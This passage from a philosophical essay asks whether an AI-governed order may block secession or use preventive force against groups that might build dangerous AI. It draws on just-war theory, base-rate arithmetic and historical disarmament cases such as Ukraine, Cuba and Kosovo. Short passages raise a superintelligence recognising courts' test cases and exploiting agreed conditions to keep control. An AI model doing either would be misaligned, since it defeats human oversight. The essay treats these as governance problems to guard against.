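*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) reports an answer that Buchanan has since offered. Buchanan would direct preventive force at people who are now "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others, even if the harm would come later. This works fairly well for a group that has started training an AI it has no idea how to control, but not for one that owns a data centre and has no plans to train such an AI. Lee's objection therefore still counts against refusing a group exit because of what it could do.

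Others doubt that supervision would produce reliable judgements. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, points out that a government considering war has reasons to withhold some of its intelligence, and that a group can reason as badly as one person. Lister also complains that Buchanan pays too little attention to civilian deaths, which are almost certain in even the most precise attacks. Banta imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under rules like Buchanan and Keohane's, and concludes that the rules would not have done enough to reduce the suffering that followed.

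An order might avoid some of that suffering. Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, argues that preventive wars usually have to replace the enemy's government, because the danger comes from its leaders' intentions. With AI, much of the danger comes from the chips, which the order could destroy or disable without occupying the island. Lee also thinks that rules on the use of force often depend on bright lines, which a judgement about someone's future aggression cannot provide. A limit on training compute would be a bright line, although the order would still need a good reason for where it set the limit.

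### What AI writers would permit

Some writers on AI expect governments to use force against dangerous projects, or want them to be ready to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a race between states to build superintelligence. In the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that built one would either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger everyone. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and might threaten cyberattacks. The threat alone could be enough to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the attacks could extend to physical strikes on the computers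 and power supplies needed for training.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes states threatening to "preemptively sabotage" projects they see as imminent threats to their survival. The newsletter calls this preventive sabotage. The word matters because pre-emption is much easier to defend than prevention. Sabotage would be close to pre-emption if the training of a superintelligence would finish next week and nobody could contain the result, but it would be prevention if the islanders had only ordered the chips.

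Much of this predicts what frightened states will do. Like Butt's account of why states fight secessionists, it does not show that they would be right to do it. The proposal also works only if each side can sabotage the other's projects. Two superintelligences that each governed half the world might deter each other this way, and might both threaten an island between them. Islanders under a singleton could not sabotage its projects, so only the singleton could threaten sabotage.

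Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. In their online supplement *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they agree with Scher and colleagues that signatories might have to use military force, as a last resort, against a state determined to build it anyway.

If any superintelligence built under present conditions would kill everyone, proving that a group is building one is enough to justify stopping it. An AI-governed order whose own AI was safe could not assume that the islanders' AI would kill everyone. Even if it correctly identified what they were building, it could be wrong about what would happen next.

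### Ten harmless groups for each dangerous one

Suppose that one departing group in 1,000 would build a catastrophic AI, and that the order has a test that catches 99 per cent of these groups and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 departing groups, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless groups. About 91 per cent of the 1,098 flagged groups would therefore be harmless.

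An order would deal with far fewer groups than that. If about 150 wanted to leave, the test would probably flag one or two, and there would be an 86 per cent chance that none of the 150 was dangerous.

A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. This table shows what share of flagged groups would be harmless after one test and after two, assuming both are as accurate as the test in the example.

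| Groups that are dangerous | Harmless share of groups flagged once | Harmless share of groups flagged twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

Real tests would rarely be so independent. If the first flagged the islanders because they kept their research secret, the second might flag them for the same reason. Nobody could properly measure the accuracy of either test, because no group is known to have built a catastrophic AI. The share of dangerous groups would also be a guess.

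Someone who wants to minimise expected harm could accept all these figures and still refuse every flagged group. Each has a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and refusal would reliably prevent it, letting one flagged group leave would add about 720 million expected deaths.

The same reasoning would also apply to groups that passed the test. About one in 99,000 of them would be dangerous, an average of about 80,000 expected deaths for each group that passed. A strict expected-harm calculation might therefore prevent every group from leaving, which would make the test pointless.

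Someone who gives rights more weight would start with the people the order restricts. In the eighteenth century, the English judge William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under the test, the order would do the reverse and restrict ten harmless groups for each dangerous one. McMahan was uneasy about quarantining a child who was 99 per cent likely to kill, and each of these groups is 91 per cent likely to be harmless.

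Blackstone's maxim is harder to accept when the guilty person who escapes could kill everyone. Most people who take rights seriously think a large enough disaster can override those rights, and a 9 per cent chance of human extinction might be enough. They could still insist on a less drastic measure if one was available, such as letting the group leave without its chips if that would lower the chance of catastrophe to one in a million. The expected harm would then be 8,000 deaths. That is a large number, but societies accept risks in that range for the sake of freedom, for example by letting people drive.

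The two views also disagree about whether it is a mistake to stop a harmless group from leaving. Someone who minimises expected harm thinks the refusal was right if the odds justified it, while someone who gives rights more weight thinks the order wronged the group, even if nobody could have known better, and owes the group something.

### The order as judge in its own cause

All these numbers would come from the order, which would also be a party to the dispute. It might want to keep the island for its chip factories, or to avoid setting a precedent, and a slightly higher estimate of the danger would give it an excuse to stop the group.

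Secession raises this problem even among humans. The philosopher Wayne Norman, who has argued that the law should regulate secession, saw the need for an impartial body to decide whether a group has good enough reason to leave. Neither side is a reliable judge, since secessionists tend to exaggerate their grievances and governments tend to deny them. An impartial judge is needed at least as much when the dispute is about a future danger, because the islanders cannot prove that they will never build something dangerous.

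A court can be useful without being completely separate from the state. Canada's federal government appoints the judges of its Supreme Court, and Quebec's government refused to take part when the Court considered secession in 1998. The Court nevertheless ruled partly against the federal government by imposing the duty to negotiate. It could do this because the government was used to obeying it and the judges could understand the arguments on both sides.

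Human judges in an AI-governed order might not be able to understand the evidence, because the order's forecast could depend on millions of small observations and on science that no human had learned. Rost's point that theories of government assume comparable minds applies here, since people usually expect officials to give reasons that others can assess. Lazar's requirement that power follow legitimate procedures is also hard to meet if the procedure ends with a number that nobody can question.

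People accept some judgements they cannot follow. Patients trust surgeons because other surgeons can check their work and hospitals record how many patients die. The order could earn some trust in the same way by publishing forecasts on many subjects and letting people see how often it was right. But a good record on harvests and elections would not show that its warnings about secessionists were honest, particularly if it had something to gain from them. A court could also test it with invented cases in which only the judges knew whether the group was dangerous, though a superintelligence might well recognise them as tests.

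Evidence that is hard to find may still be easy to check. Only a superintelligence might notice an illegal data centre in a billion satellite images, but human inspectors could then visit the building. The judges could also have people check a purchase record, a training log or a laboratory sample. They could not do the same with a prediction that the islanders' grandchildren will probably change their minds about AI. A court could therefore require evidence that humans can check before it lets the order refuse exit or use force. The court would sometimes ignore a true warning as a result, and how often it could safely do so would depend on how well the order could contain a group after it left.

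### Safeguards against error

The islanders would need to see the evidence to answer it. Some of it might be dangerous to publish, because explaining why a laboratory's work could start a pandemic might teach others how to start one. Since the late 1990s, Britain has used security-cleared lawyers in some deportation cases that rely on secret intelligence. The lawyers can see the evidence and challenge it, but they usually cannot discuss it with the people they represent. This arrangement seriously handicaps the defence, but it would still be better than letting the order rely on evidence that nobody else had seen.

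The islanders could also ask for a second opinion from an AI that the order had not built. In the table's main example, a group that failed the first test and then passed an independent second one would be back to a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous. But if the order and the second AI had learned from the same data, they might make the same mistakes. A rival superintelligence would be more independent, though it might want the island to leave for reasons of its own. The judges could give more weight to anything it conceded against its own interest.

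If there were no time for a hearing, the order could act first, as with a temporary tightening of the ban, but it would have to restore whatever it had stopped if the court then ruled against it. Refusals of exit could lapse after two years unless the order brought new evidence. If the order had watched the islanders closely for those two years and found nothing more, that would be a reason to think them less dangerous, which answers its likely objection that the danger does not shrink just because time has passed.

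Compensating a group that was wrongly kept in would be much harder than compensating a country that was wrongly attacked. Buchanan and Keohane's impartial body could check after a war whether the weapons had existed, as people did in Iraq after 2003. A group that the order has kept in never gets the chance to show that it would have been harmless, so the order could repeat the same mistake for a century without anyone being able to prove it.

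The simplest solution would be to compensate every group that the order refuses because of a forecast, without trying to work out which ones were harmless. McMahan's reasoning about the child supports this, since the child has done nothing wrong yet and is therefore owed a good life, whatever he would have done later. In the example, about 9 per cent of the payments would go to groups that really were dangerous, which seems a small drawback if the rest are treated fairly. A group that the order had caught carrying out an actual plan would have no claim to compensation.

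Buchanan and Keohane propose penalties for those who wrongly oppose action. These would fail against the worst dangers, as would compensation after the event, because nobody would be left to impose them. Judges who wrongly ruled against a group would probably never find out, so they might become too cautious and side with the order almost every time. It would be worth publishing how often they did.

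A court would also need a way to make the order obey. Buchanan and Keohane's escrow could help if someone other than the order held the assets, but a singleton could take them back at any time. The judges could bind a singleton only if its designers had built it to accept their rulings, and the islanders would have to trust that the designers had done so.

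## What happened when independence came with security conditions

Several countries have gained or regained independence on conditions meant to keep other people safe. Human governments, not a superintelligence, enforced those conditions, but the cases still offer some evidence about whether a country under such conditions can really govern itself and whether both sides keep their promises.

### Three new states with nuclear weapons

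The closest case to an island leaving with its data centre is the breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991, which left nuclear weapons in four new countries. Russia had more than two-thirds of them. Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal, including 1,240 warheads on long-range missiles, about 600 nuclear cruise missiles and about 2,600 shorter-range weapons. Kazakhstan had the fourth-largest, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles and more than 100 shorter-range weapons. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) uses archives and interviews to reconstruct how Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus came to give up all their nuclear weapons.

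Foreign governments could not stop these countries from leaving, but they could withhold recognition. On 16 December 1991 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, agreed guidelines for recognising new states in the region, which the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 17 December 1991* (1991) reproduces. A new state had to respect human rights, minorities and existing borders, and accept all relevant commitments on disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation. On 12 December the American secretary of state, James Baker, had said that republics seeking complete independence should join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. But the United States did not insist on a formal pledge before recognising Kazakhstan on 25 December, and accepted a private assurance from its president, Nursultan Nazarbaev.

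According to Budjeryn, nobody in Washington seriously feared an attack by any of the three. American officials worried mainly about precedent, because new nuclear states could weaken the treaty shortly before its members had to decide whether to extend it.

The new governments did not fully control the weapons. Only the Russian president and the commander of a joint force based in Moscow could authorise a launch. Ukraine wanted a device that would let it block a launch, but the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems said nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. The speaker of the Belarusian parliament told members that "we have nothing to do with these weapons".

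Ukraine might have been able to take control of the weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes within 12 to 18 months. But the weapons also needed Russian maintenance, and Volodymyr Horbulin, then Ukraine's national security adviser, later recalled that Ukraine lacked the money and time to make them an independent deterrent. Both accounts could be right, because breaking the codes would have been easier than keeping the warheads working for decades. Ukraine had the makings of a rival capability, but it probably could not have used the weapons when it became independent.

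Some leaders of Ukraine's independence movement wanted to get rid of the country's nuclear weapons because the weapons tied it to Moscow. One of them, the diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko, argued that Ukraine could not be fully independent as a nuclear power, since its forces would always be linked to Russia's. Islanders whose data centre ran only with the order's software and spare parts might also conclude that they could not be fully independent while they kept it.

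### What each side promised

Belarus asked for nothing in return for giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and an American negotiator compared persuading it to "kicking open an open door". Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had contaminated about a fifth of its land, and its parliament had declared in 1990 that it wanted the country to be free of nuclear weapons.

In early 1992 Nazarbaev tried to bargain, describing Kazakhstan as a temporary nuclear state and asking the United States to promise immediate help if anyone attacked it. The Americans refused. He gave way that May, after signing a defence treaty with Russia and other neighbours, and while seeking a very large investment from the American oil company Chevron.

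On 23 May 1992 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol with Russia and the United States. The protocol made the three countries parties to START, an American-Soviet treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, and committed them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as soon as possible. The United States would have preferred to deal only with Russia over START, but there were missiles in the other three countries, whose governments could have refused to let inspectors in.

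Ukraine held out the longest. It wanted recognition that it owned the weapons, payment for the uranium in them, help with the cost of disarming and strong security guarantees. In early 1992 it stopped sending shorter-range weapons to Russia because it had no proof that Russia was destroying them, and it resumed only after the two presidents agreed how to verify the destruction. A summit in September 1993 failed partly because the Russian draft covered "all" the warheads, while Ukraine wanted it to cover only those that START limited. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, paid for by the United States, in return for the material in the warheads.

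Budjeryn thinks American pressure sometimes backfired. Leaders struggling with economic collapse found that visiting diplomats asked first about nuclear weapons, and some concluded that the weapons were worth keeping. An order that showed interest in the islanders only because of their data centre could likewise persuade them to keep it.

Ukraine's parliament voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1994. On 5 December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine their promises in return. The full text is in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994). The three powers promised to:

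- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- refrain from using or threatening force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons;
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies;
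- consult if a question arose about these commitments.

Nobody promised to defend Ukraine, and the memorandum set no penalty for violations. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. The English text uses the word "assurances" and the Ukrainian and Russian texts use "guarantees", but American negotiators had consistently refused to offer more than assurances.

Ukrainian leaders knew that the promises were weak. When Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it therefore stated in its accession law that it would regard force, threats or economic coercion by a nuclear state as a danger to its "supreme interests", the treaty's ground for withdrawal.

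### After the weapons had gone

The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in May 1996 and Belarus that November. Belarus's new president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, had delayed the removal of the last 18 missiles in the hope of closer ties with Russia.

Ukraine had kept its commitments under the memorandum, but Russia broke its most important one when it seized Crimea in 2014 and then sent forces into the east of the country. Ukraine called for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia did not attend. In February 2022 Russia launched a full invasion. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, although the memorandum did not require them to.

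People still disagree about whether Ukraine was wrong to disarm. Euromaidan Press emphasises that Ukraine gave in to American threats of isolation and Russian threats to cut off oil and gas. It also cites a 1993 poll in which 45.3 per cent of Ukrainians wanted nuclear status and 35 per cent preferred disarmament. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* argues that Ukraine would have suffered far worse, long before 2014, if it had not disarmed.

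A working Ukrainian deterrent might well have prevented the invasion in 2022. But Ukraine would first have had to get through a year or more in which everyone knew it was building the weapons and it could not yet use them. Russia would have had a strong reason to attack then, and the West would have had little sympathy for Ukraine. Islanders who tried to keep a dangerous AI project would face a similar period of weakness.

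Ukraine had a strong claim to protection, whichever side is right about this. Other countries had pressed it to disarm largely for their own benefit. On Nozick's reasoning about compensation, those who take away a group's means of defence should make up for the loss.

Apart from the weapons, the three countries ran their own affairs, with their own armies, currencies, courts and foreign policies, so the narrow ban left them with real independence. But they were an easy test, because none had left the Soviet Union to acquire nuclear weapons, and Budjeryn finds that none seriously considered keeping them permanently. They resemble the islanders who want to live without advanced AI much more than those who want to build their own.

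### Four other sets of conditions

Four other cases show how much the terms can vary. Austria was an occupied country regaining its independence, and North Korea was already independent when it accepted its conditions, so neither seceded.

| Case | Main conditions | Enforcer | How long they lasted | What the country still governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | No treaties that weakened its independence, limits on debt, disease control, land for American naval bases, and a right for the United States to intervene | The United States alone | 1901 to 1934, though the base at Guantánamo Bay remains | Elections and most laws, until the United States chose to step in |
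| Austria | No union with Germany and no nuclear weapons or guided missiles, alongside a separate promise of neutrality | The four powers that had occupied it, with no right to return | From 1955; most of the weapons limits lapsed in 1990, but neutrality continues | Almost everything except military alliances and the forbidden weapons |
| Kosovo | Protection for minorities, only a small, lightly armed force, and no union with another state | An international representative who could annul laws and dismiss officials, with NATO troops and EU police and judges | Supervision from 2008 to 2012 | Most domestic affairs, subject to the representative's veto |
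| North Korea | No nuclear weapons, and international inspections | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which reported to the UN Security Council | 1985 to 2003 | Everything else |

### When the enforcer wants something

Cuba's conditions gave an outside power the most control. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Congress declared in the Teller Amendment that it did not intend to keep Cuba. But after winning, the Americans would not withdraw their army until the Cubans accepted the eight conditions of the Platt Amendment. According to *The United States, Cuba, and the Platt Amendment, 1901*, the Cubans writing the constitution tried several times to reject or change the terms before accepting them by 16 votes to 11. The United States had also promised a trade treaty that would open its market to Cuban sugar.

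Elihu Root, the secretary of war who drafted the conditions, was frank about American interests. *The Origin and Purpose of the Platt Amendment* quotes him as saying the United States had become the guarantor of Cuba's independence and of stable government there "for our own protection". He thought it fortunate that Cubans needed the same things, and assured them that intervention would not mean "intermeddling or interference" in their government's affairs.

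The Platt Amendment let the United States intervene in Cuba to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Almost any serious disorder could justify intervention under that wording, and only the United States decided whether it did. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* records interventions under these terms in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. In 1906 the Liberal Party rebelled because it believed the government had cheated it in an election. The Cuban president asked for American troops and resigned, and Americans governed the country until 1909. The Liberals won the election that the Americans organised, so the rebellion helped them gain the power they had failed to win in the earlier election. A broad right to intervene can therefore distort a country's politics even if the intervening power means well.

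One condition, much easier to justify than the others, required Cuba to carry out plans to prevent epidemics, partly to protect ports in the southern United States. Yellow fever was a real danger, and the condition is quite close to the limits on biology that an order might set for the island. If the United States had asked only for this, it would have had little excuse to take over Cuba's government.

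Cuba's experience supports giving an enforcement AI one narrow job and letting someone else interpret its instructions. Ukraine's experience supports also choosing an enforcer that does not want to control the departing group. Russia took away Ukraine's nuclear weapons and later invaded. Its policy on Belarus also changed with its interests, and in 2023 it began to station nuclear weapons there again, under its own control. Budjeryn notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits this, so Russia could undo much of what Belarus's disarmament had achieved without breaking the treaty.

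### Protecting people who have disarmed

Austria's treaty contained a promise much like Ukraine's. In the State Treaty of 15 May 1955, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, which had occupied Austria since 1945, declared that they would respect its independence and territory, but they did not commit to defending it. The Soviet Union had agreed to leave once Austria had promised to be neutral. The Austrian parliament adopted permanent neutrality on 26 October, the day after the deadline for foreign troops to leave, so that the country could say it had chosen neutrality freely.

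Nobody has invaded Austria since, but the Cold War balance of power explains this better than the wording of the promise. Each side preferred a neutral Austria to one allied with the other side, and the Soviet Union could not have attacked without risking war with NATO. Ukraine had no such balance to protect it in 2014, when the United States and Britain were unwilling to fight Russia.

Kosovo relied on foreign troops for its security instead of a promise. In 2007 the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari proposed that Kosovo become independent under international supervision. Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council, but Kosovo committed to following it when it declared independence in February 2008. The plan limited Kosovo's security force to 2,500 active members without tanks or heavy artillery, too weak a force to stop the Serbian army. But the thousands of NATO soldiers already in Kosovo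 stayed. Serbia still rejects Kosovo's independence but has not tried to retake the territory by force.

An assurance is most useful when someone has the forces to uphold it and a reason to use them. An order with an overwhelming lead could easily protect the islanders from everyone else, at much less risk than NATO would have run by fighting Russia for Ukraine. Protecting them from the order itself would be much harder, because the order would also be the guarantor.

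Ukraine's experience suggests that disarming in stages is a partial remedy. While it still had warheads, Ukraine could suspend deliveries and get a better agreement. The islanders could hand over their chips in several batches, each after the order had done something it could not easily reverse, such as building defences that the islanders controlled. But the data centre would stay dangerous for longer, so staging would suit islanders with an ordinary data centre much better than a group that was close to finishing a powerful AI.

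### How conditions come to an end

Neither the Platt Amendment nor Austria's limits on weapons had an end date. The Platt Amendment lasted until 1934, when Cuban nationalism and widespread criticism led President Franklin Roosevelt to give it up as part of a friendlier policy towards Latin America. In 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Austria announced that it considered most of its limits obsolete but kept the bans on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the four powers accepted this. In both cases the conditions outlasted much of the original reason for them, and the weaker country had to wait for politics elsewhere to change.

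Kosovo's plan was better designed in this respect. It called for a review of the international representative's powers after two years, and for those powers to end once Kosovo had carried out the plan's terms. A group of 25 governments decided in September 2012 that it had. Those governments had supported Kosovo's independence and wanted the supervision to succeed, so they had little reason to prolong it. An order that wanted to keep the island might never decide that the islanders had met its terms.

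Even a fixed date may offer less protection than it seems to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members were to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1993 Dmytro Pavlychko, a Ukrainian politician who opposed joining, dismissed it as likely to expire in 1995. But in May 1995, five months after the Budapest Memorandum and soon after Ukraine had joined the treaty, the members extended it indefinitely. A ban on the island's AI that came up for renewal every 25 years would have the same problem if the order could make it permanent at the first renewal.

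Ukraine could still withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X lets any member leave after giving three months' notice and stating its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended it with one day left. The following year it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The Security Council did nothing to stop it, partly because China opposed sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

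North Korea had kept a reactor and thousands of used fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium, so its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly made a difference. After 2014 Ukraine had a much better reason to withdraw, but it had no nuclear weapons to go back to, and it stayed in the treaty. A right to end the conditions is therefore much less dangerous when the group no longer has the equipment. This supports the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty that a departing country must give up its chips first. But inspectors can count warheads and fuel rods more reliably than copies of software, and a warhead does not become cheaper to build each year as AI training does.

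### Leaving with nobody else to turn to

Most of these countries could seek help from a powerful friend or from a rival of the power they feared. Ukraine received Western weapons, Kosovo had NATO's support, and China shielded North Korea from its critics in the Security Council. Austria benefited from both sides of the Cold War. Cuba got the most intrusive conditions. It also had the least choice, because Spain had lost the war and no other power was likely to challenge the United States so close to the American coast.

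A group leaving a singleton would be even more isolated than Cuba. There would be no foreign power to arm it, trade with it or protest on its behalf, and it could not wait for a rival to weaken the order. History therefore gives little reason to expect that conditional independence from a singleton would be as real as Austria's or Kazakhstan's. If two superintelligences shared the world, the group might become neutral, as Austria did, but it could also end up like Ukraine, with one power determined to control it and the other unwilling to go to war over it.

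In Cuba's case, much of the restraint came from inside the United States. Congress had promised in the Teller Amendment not to keep the island, and critics of the Platt Amendment later helped bring about its repeal. An AI-governed order could have similar safeguards if its designers built them in, or if people who remained inside it could still influence what it did. But a government can keep such a promise and still defeat its purpose. The United States never annexed Cuba, but before leaving it made the Cubans write an American right to intervene into their constitution. A superintelligence would probably be much better at finding ways to do this. A promise to let groups leave would therefore need to list what the order may never demand in return.
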